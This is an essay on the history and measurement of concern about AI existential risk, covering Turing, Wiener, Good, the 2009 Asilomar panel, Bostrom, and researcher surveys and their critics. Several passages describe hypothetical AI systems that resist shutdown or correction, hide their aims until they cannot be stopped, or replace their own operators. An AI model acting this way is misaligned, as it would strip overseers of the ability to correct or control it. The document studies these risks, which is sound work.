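# Academics, public figures and AI risk: who has spoken, who has signed, and why many have not

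## Early warnings about AI and how few people voiced them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The idea of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an existential disaster as one that either wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (Bostrom 2009). A future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important would therefore count. Since at least 1951, computer scientists and mathematicians have raised the possibility that AI could cause such a disaster, but only a handful did so in the first sixty years.

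The basic argument starts from the fact that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all intellectual tasks. A system pursues whatever goal its programming or training has actually given it, which may differ from the goal its makers intended. In a weak system, people can notice the difference and fix it. A system more capable than people could foresee the fix and prevent it, even without any hostility toward them, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the system has been switched off or altered. If it also had the means to act in the world, people could lose control permanently. Critics have mostly doubted either that anyone will build such a machine soon or that it would have any drive to resist correction.

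AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially accidents and loss of control over very capable ones. A large part of it is alignment, the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. AI ethics deals with harm that is already happening, such as bias, surveillance and decisions nobody is accountable for. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compared AI safety with research on fairness in machine learning and found that safety researchers start from the danger of extinction, while fairness researchers start from inequality. Fairness research began among people who worked on data mining, and gained momentum when the news organisation ProPublica investigated racial inequalities in software that courts use for pretrial detention. It has had its own conference since 2017. In 2021, safety researchers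 still had no conference of their own and met at workshops within larger AI conferences.

Misuse is a separate matter. When someone uses AI to write a computer virus or design a pathogen, the system does what its user wants, and the user is the problem. Misuse could also be catastrophic on a large enough scale, but the argument above does not depend on anyone being malicious.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

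In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a small research institute in California, published a timeline called *AI Risk & Opportunity* under the pseudonym lukeprog. It opens with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged his readers to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race. Among scientists, the warnings start with Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, who gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a guest on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. Most of the talk was about how a machine might learn from experience and why people were wrong to say that no machine could think for them. Turing also expected that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he didn't propose doing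 anything about it.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how people could lose control of a machine they had built. He began with a checkers program that adjusted its strategy from the record of earlier games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had written it. People may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but Wiener worried that they would understand it too late to stop it. An off switch doesn't help someone who does not yet know there is a reason to press it. He imagined a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A more serious example was a machine that learns from war games when to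 launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points even though the nation does not survive. Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Decades later, researchers named this the alignment problem.

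Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This is a good answer to Butler but a weaker one to Wiener, whose bottle factory has no will of its own either and causes trouble because it runs as instructed. Later writers placed much of the danger in the subsidiary intentions that Samuel mentioned in passing, the intermediate aims a machine works out on its way to a goal.

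Wiener complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the risk, but journalists were curious about it, and readers of American magazines in the 1960s could have come across the idea. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might some day get the upper hand. He answered that there was "definitely" that danger if people failed to take a realistic attitude, and he blamed intellectual laziness. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, opened with Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice.

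The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a reason to think the danger could come suddenly. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though most writers date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

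I. J. Good was mostly in favour of building an ultraintelligent machine. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He mentioned the danger only as a proviso, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Late in life he came to think that "survival" should read "extinction", according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, extracts of which Roanoke College has put online.

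Good had already gone further in a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes at length. He argued that being ready to cut the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, recommend that they be paid well, and later replace them with robots. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he wanted someone to found an association to study the matter, but nobody acted on the proposal. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) were apparently the first to cite the paper for its discussion of superintelligence.

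### The 2009 Asilomar panel

The main scientific society for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In the panel's published terms of reference, AAAI mentioned Good's intelligence explosion by name and promised a response to concerns about "loss of human control". The panel had 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni. In February 2009, 19 people met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975.

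*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that looked at these questions suggested that AI researchers tell outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and turn attention back to shorter-term problems such as privacy, legal liability and criminal uses of AI. Panelists did agree that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone judged its likelihood.

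This is strong evidence of what leading AI researchers thought in 2009, but it is thin as an argument. Horvitz and Selman wrote of sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not explain it. They came closest when explaining why their meeting differed from the one in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, in a field that was moving fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress is a reason to think there is time, but it has no bearing on whether people could control a very capable system once somebody had built one.

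In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk given about five years later, Selman recalled that the risk warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He reported that sentiment had since changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", though this is one well-placed person's impression and isn't based on a count. His main explanation for the change was that machine perception had finally begun to work, after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that somebody would provide the input, and those methods all became useful once systems could see and hear. Neural networks, which many in the field had abandoned, turned out to have needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman also saw no consensus on what to do.

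### Who wrote about the subject before 2014

The outsiders the panel had in mind were few. The timeline by lukeprog has thirteen entries for the 130 years from Butler to 1993. Three are Good's, and four rest at least partly on plays or novels. The timeline is incomplete (Wiener is missing), but a fuller list would not be long. Muehlhauser and Salamon cite ten authors for the years before their own paper, including the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff and the philosopher David Chalmers. Not everyone who saw the danger wanted to avoid it. The roboticist Hans Moravec granted in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and argued for building them anyway, reasoning that a fast-growing culture has a better chance against asteroids and deadly viruses.

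In the 1990s the conversation moved online. The extropians mailing list, which enthusiasts for radical technological progress started in 1991, carried hundreds of discussions of such ideas, many of them private at the time. Bostrom took part, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote dozens of articles on the subject, mostly for blogs and the forum LessWrong, where few academics would see them. The institute had few peer-reviewed publications. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a 2012 forum post, lists five from 2000 to 2011, four of them by Yudkowsky, and eight from 2012, which was not yet over. Meanwhile, Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005, and Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012.

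Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that an AI with expert skill in software engineering might improve its own algorithms until it far surpassed people, and that it might hide its real aims until nobody could stop it. Its makers would therefore have to get its goals right beforehand. Little of this was new. Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* had already featured a machine that conceals its powers and waits. But Bostrom's long academic book gave sceptics a case they could answer chapter by chapter. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a review for charitable donors, recommended it as the most detailed argument for one particular risk from AI but did not endorse all of it. By the end of 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all voiced concern, and thousands of people had signed an open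 letter on AI research.

### Three meanings of "limited discussion"

The claim that discussion of AI risk has been limited may mean that few papers exist, that few researchers are concerned, or that few people have publicly said they are concerned. All three are measurable, and each can change without the others.

A count of papers on AI risk depends heavily on which papers are included. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, another forum post, generally includes only sources with an extended analysis of AI risk, and leaves out most of the literature on machine ethics, the study of how machines might behave morally. A looser rule would have produced a much longer list. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that Scopus, a large database of academic papers, held about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". A search for that phrase would probably miss both Wiener and Good, and other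 scholars have disputed what the comparison proves. A count can also rise because one small group publishes more. The Singularity Institute published more peer-reviewed work in part of 2012 than in the previous twelve years, but this does not show whether more AI researchers had begun to worry.

Researchers can worry about AI without writing or signing anything, so their concern is harder to observe than their public statements. The only good way to measure it is to survey many researchers, and even then the results depend on who replies and how the question is worded. The shift that Selman described happened before the 2015 open letter gave researchers an obvious place to sign, so a count of public declarations would have missed it.

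Public statements are the easiest of the three to count. A public statement is a text published with named signatories, whether an open letter, a formal declaration or a single sentence. Signing takes a minute and requires no research, so an actor or a bishop can do it as easily as a computer scientist, and the number of signatories can rise sharply in a week while the number of papers barely changes. Statements can also come years ahead of the research. By 2021 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had publicly backed the concern, but Andrus and colleagues still described AI safety as a "nascent research community".

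## What AI researchers say about extinction risk in surveys

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Katja Grace, who leads the project, has run the survey four times since 2016. The latest results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

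AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably contains too few people from frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish less at such venues. The answers were also 21 months old when the results appeared, so they don't reflect what researchers concluded from progress in 2025 and 2026.

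Researchers disagreed widely. Each saw one of three versions of the extinction question. Of the 1,489 who answered, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A minority gave very high numbers, so the mean is well above the median.

### The AI Impacts surveys since 2016

Researchers' views have changed less since 2023 than the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% suggests. The mean answer to the same question was already 16.2% in 2023, a figure that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes for comparison with a Harvard audience. People usually give probabilities as round numbers, so few answer 7% or 8%, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small group changes its answers. The two samples also contained different people. Still, 10% is the highest median so far for this question, and researchers now also expect high-level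 machine intelligence sooner. AI Impacts uses that term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% (10% in one wording) | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% (10% in one wording) | 2047 |
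| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% (general wording) | 2042 |

The 2016 survey mentioned human extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents gave a probability to each of five long-run effects that high-level machine intelligence might have on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists the medians as 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. Half of respondents thought I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, 29% thought it likely, and the rest put the chances at about even. These answers fit Bart Selman's impression that opinion had moved since the sceptical Asilomar panel of 2009, though the panel and the surveyed conference authors were different groups.

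The share of researchers who said AI safety should have a higher priority also rose, from 47% in 2016 to 68% in a later survey by another team, described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 72% by 2024. Wanting more safety work doesn't necessarily mean worrying about extinction. The survey with the 68% figure defined AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following the operator's intentions, which someone worried only about unreliable medical software could also want.

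The 2024 respondents also disagreed about slowing down. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reported that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

### The London survey

In the summer of 2024, half a year before AI Impacts' latest survey, a University College London team asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team published its first findings in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that only 3% had named existential risk.

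Their sample was larger than any of Grace's and drew on a wider population, which included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They gathered some 43,000 papers that had appeared since 2020 in four AI-related sections of an online preprint repository, randomly selected 99,516 of the people who wrote them, and received 4,260 usable responses from 92 countries. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

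In all, 3,718 people answered the open question, and the team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%) were less common than hype (5.1%).

O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the replies into 51 categories, so each category is small. They counted existential risk separately from alignment and control, and from "disempowerment" (1.0%), although their sample answer for disempowerment describes people losing power as AI systems become more capable. Together, the three categories come to at most 8.4%, and possibly less, because one reply could carry up to three labels. The team itself combined the categories related to misuse, and found that nearly 25% of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So the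 3% understates how many people had loss of control in mind, but misuse is about three times as common whether one compares single categories or groups.

The same researchers were optimistic overall. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding shares were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. This comparison is rough because one sample was global and the other British, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. The two groups mostly agreed on harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both most often picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse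 customer service, while the researchers' was reduced contact between people.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The team deliberately left AGI undefined, so some of the 51% may have meant something modest by it. Only 5% of those who expected AGI gave existential risk or alignment as their first worry, compared with 1% of those who did not expect it. Those who expected AGI were also much less likely to give hype as their first worry (2% against 10%).

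### How both results can be true

A researcher could think there is a 10% chance that AI eventually causes extinction or something equally bad, and still not name that as her greatest worry. She would answer 10% to AI Impacts, but she might well answer misinformation to the London team, because she is certain that people are already using AI to deceive voters, or because she can do something about it. If every researcher answered this way, Grace would report a median of 10% and the London team would report that nobody put existential risk first. Another researcher could put the chance of extinction at 1% and still call it the greatest worry because so much is at stake.

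In 2024 AI Impacts also asked Grace's respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% said substantial or extreme concern for AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% said the same for each of three other scenarios, which were dangerous groups getting hold of tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality. The share was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. So this group, whose median for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, also ranked everyday and political harms above a machine out of control, as the London respondents did. The London figure was much lower, at 3%, but that question allowed respondents only one answer and so did not record their other concerns.

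A 10% chance of disaster is harder to reconcile with the view that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Anyone who multiplied the probability by the size of the loss would need to expect enormous benefits in the other 90% of cases. Some researchers do expect that, and in 2016 the median probability given to an extremely good outcome was four times that given to an extremely bad one. Others may have been thinking of the next few years when the London team asked about risks and benefits, and of the distant future when AI Impacts asked about extinction. Many people also don't combine their opinions into one overall calculation. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, published in 2025, suggests that mixed feelings are normal. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, it placed 40.9% of the scientists in an "ambivalent" group that saw both high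 risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive.

The London team goes beyond its data when it advises policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Unlike AI Impacts, the team did not ask about likelihood. A ranking of what worries people most is useful, but it does not show how likely the lower-ranked dangers are.

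### Who answers

Only a small minority of the people each team invited answered its survey. The response rates became a point of dispute in October 2025, when Grace defended her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She put her own 2023 rate at 15% and the London survey's at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues put theirs at 7.6%.

The London figures differ because each side counted different people. Of the 99,516 researchers who received an invitation, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and 4,260 (4.3%) gave answers that the team analysed. Grace used the strictest count for London and a looser one for her own survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that her 15% is the 2,778 people who entered any answer, out of 18,459 working email addresses. The London team divided by every address on its list. About 14% of the people Grace contacted in 2023 reached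 the last question. The fair comparison is therefore about 15% against 7.6% for people who began, or 14% against 5.3% for people who finished. Grace's response rate was two to three times London's, rather than almost four times. Her lead had narrowed by 2024, when 10% replied and AI Impacts analysed the answers of 8%.

Grace also objected that the London team had discarded 20% of its completed surveys. This objection is weak, because the team says it kept only people who had ticked a consent box, and AI Impacts itself removed 23% of its 2024 replies.

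A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Grace has better evidence on this than the London team, which concedes that interested people were probably more likely to reply. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations, including those of well-known AI safety organisations, and saw no systematic difference in who replied, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Women were only about two thirds as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher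 estimates of the risk, so their under-representation would have lowered the overall result.

Her best evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers produced the headline figure comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. People who had barely thought about the issue are unlikely to have filled in a long survey to promote it. But their answers also mean that many of the estimates are first impressions from experts in other subjects.

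Researchers who think the whole topic is misguided might not take part, which would push the results the other way. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take the 2023 survey because of how it framed its questions. Grace estimates that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If the same share left in 2024, and all of them thought as Dietterich did and would have put the chance of extinction at zero, including them would cut the proportion giving at least 10% from 51% to about 43%. The median would then fall below 10%, but probably not by much.

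The large majority of the researchers invited never opened the survey. If nearly all of them thought the risk negligible, the true median would be negligible too, and the answers alone cannot rule that out. But for their views on the risk to have kept them away, tens of thousands of researchers would have had to guess the survey's content from an invitation that did not mention it. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Twelve used it. Two objected to consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down, and most gave other reasons, though twelve people are too few to be conclusive.

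### How the wording affects the answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different objection to the 2023 survey, that asking about the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues add that Grace treats researchers as though they had special insight into the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

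Part of this is a claim about framing effects, which are changes in survey answers caused by the wording of the question rather than a change of opinion. AI Impacts has found very large ones in its own surveys. In 2024 its respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. When the question was instead about machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that met the first definition could presumably do every occupation too, so the 56-year gap is strong evidence that researchers have no settled view about dates.

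The extinction answers have been steadier. One version of the question covers extinction or disempowerment from AI at any time, another covers only the next 100 years, and a third covers only cases in which people fail to control an advanced system. In 2023 the general version had a median of 5% and one of the two narrower versions had a median of 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because a narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the general one that includes it. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result is a reason not to read much into a difference between 5% and 10%, including the rise from 2023 to 2024.

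The median was at least 5% under every wording AI Impacts has tried, and AI Impacts argues that this would hold under any wording. But all of those wordings name a terrible outcome and ask for a percentage, and respondents might have answered very differently if they had first listed possible futures themselves. Grace rejects the charge that the survey primes people to think of doom, because half the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned. She also says that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey reached the final page, so hardly anyone quit because they objected to the questions.

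Grace accepts that the vagueness of the outcome is a problem. The question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and nobody knows how respondents divided their percentages between the two. Some wrote in comments that they had something other than extinction in mind, and she suspects that the share for literal extinction is low. The combined question is reasonable because it matches the generally used definition of existential risk. But a headline that researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction misreports the result.

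### Whether 5% means 5%

People handle very small probabilities badly. Someone who thinks extinction is barely conceivable may write 1% or 5% because those look like small numbers, when one in a million would be closer to what they believe. The best evidence comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the usual question, a difference that would turn 5% into something like one in 20 million.

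In reply, AI Impacts notes that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or 50%, and it is unclear what those answers mean if 5% actually means one in a million. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than others, though one would expect reflection to lower inflated guesses. Finally, Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect.

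These are good replies to the idea that respondents merely round up. They are weaker against the possibility that many respondents have no probability in mind until asked, and then take their cue from the scale in front of them. If so, neither 5% nor one in 20 million is their real opinion, and the experiment shows only how easily the answer moves. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates and says they are unlikely to be very reliable. Her main claim is only that they refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That claim does not depend on whether the true median is 3% or 10%, though the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to use the number in a calculation.

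### Surveys of other groups

Who is asked can change the answer more than any wording that AI Impacts has tried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Most people who devote their careers to a danger will think it is large, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, though they are informative about the people who work on safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a higher mean estimate, 50.5%, for the Harvard audience before the event began, although its question was worded slightly differently and the audience had chosen to come.

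Mixed panels of experts give high probabilities for disasters smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasoning and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The Australian trade publication IDM reported in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* that when panel members named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%. The article also mentioned an estimate from an earlier forecasting tournament of about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century.

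In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 American AI experts with those of the public. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of adults in general. Both groups wanted more regulation.

The AAAI surveyed 475 of its members, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers may have become less sure of this by October 2026, when the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers. The Romanian technology site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 52% said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, 46% thought that current methods are or might be enough, and 22% said that AGI already exists. The size of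 any change is uncertain because the sample was small and the questions differed from the AAAI's. Of those polled by Cybernews, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would seriously endanger humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

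## Why many AI researchers were not concerned

AI researchers who were not worried about existential risk have mostly given one of four reasons: AGI is too far off, AI is a tool without goals of its own, people can always switch it off, or the danger is speculation without evidence. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, heard all four in video interviews with 97 researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly all of those interviewed had recently submitted papers to a leading machine-learning conference.

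Gates asked the researchers when, if ever, AI would have the mental abilities needed to run a company. Three quarters said at some point in the conversation that it would, but more of them expected this in 50 to 200 years than within 50. About a fifth said it never would. Gates then presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. Those who accepted the arguments were very likely to expect AGI too. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The invitation mentioned neither subject, but few people accepted it, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

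### AGI is too far off

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a member of the Asilomar panel who was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that nobody had landed there, so there was nothing useful to do about it yet. But overpopulation would build up over generations, and settlers would see it while they could still act. Wiener and Good had described a problem that people might notice only when it was too late to correct, which is a reason to start working on it before it appears.

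An early start also makes sense if the work is slow. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It argued that research should begin anyway, because making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination, like managing climate change. Some of Gates's interviewees objected to this kind of reply because it is hard to design safeguards for a machine without knowing what kind of machine it will be. Gates sympathised, since people who worried about AI in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which today's systems depend, and could hardly have made much progress on controlling it. Gates thought it would probably be right to wait if AGI were 300 years away.

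The best-known attempt to settle the matter with data was a poll by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and was also on the Asilomar panel. In March 2016 the AAAI asked 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf, which was when "we will achieve Superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

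In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked researchers when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. They objected that he had then called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated any danger further away as no danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom, whose surveys Etzioni was criticising, had asked the most-cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have used his figures to support a headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

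Etzioni's published response was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and wrote that time would tell about the rest. He did not defend his argument that superintelligence poses no threat because it is far off, and that argument seems hard to defend.

Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts have been wrong in the other direction too. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He points to a long history of AI researchers who expected human-level machines far too early.

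Progress has weakened this objection more than the other three. Etzioni's foreseeable horizon of 25 years ends in 2041, and the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. High-level machine intelligence is a lower bar than superintelligence, though, and their estimate changed a lot when the question was worded differently.

LeCun still thinks human-level AI is distant. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said current AI is "still not very good at reasoning" and will not lead to it for "quite a while". At a lecture in Paris that September, covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he argued that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, is building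 systems meant to form an internal model of the physical world and predict how it will change.

A month later in Seoul, LeCun made an exception for mathematics and software development. In other fields, he said, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). The exception is large because both fields consist mostly of reasoning, and much of AI research combines the two. Bengio had argued in 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that AI does not need every human ability to become dangerous. If it matched the best people at AI research alone, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies around the clock, and they could work on the missing abilities. So even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, he could be wrong about how long those limits will last.

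### AI is a tool without goals of its own

In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Etzioni objected that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A system can be very good at solving problems without deciding which problems to solve. LeCun similarly said in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, that there is no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over. He said people want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans are clever but not social and have no such desire.

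The usual reply is that an AI could be dangerous without any desire to dominate, because of instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and improving themselves. Gates quoted Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Hinton gave a similar explanation in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 WNYC Studios radio interview. Somebody who wants to fly home must first get to an airport. An effective AI also has to set itself subgoals, and getting more control is one that helps with almost everything.

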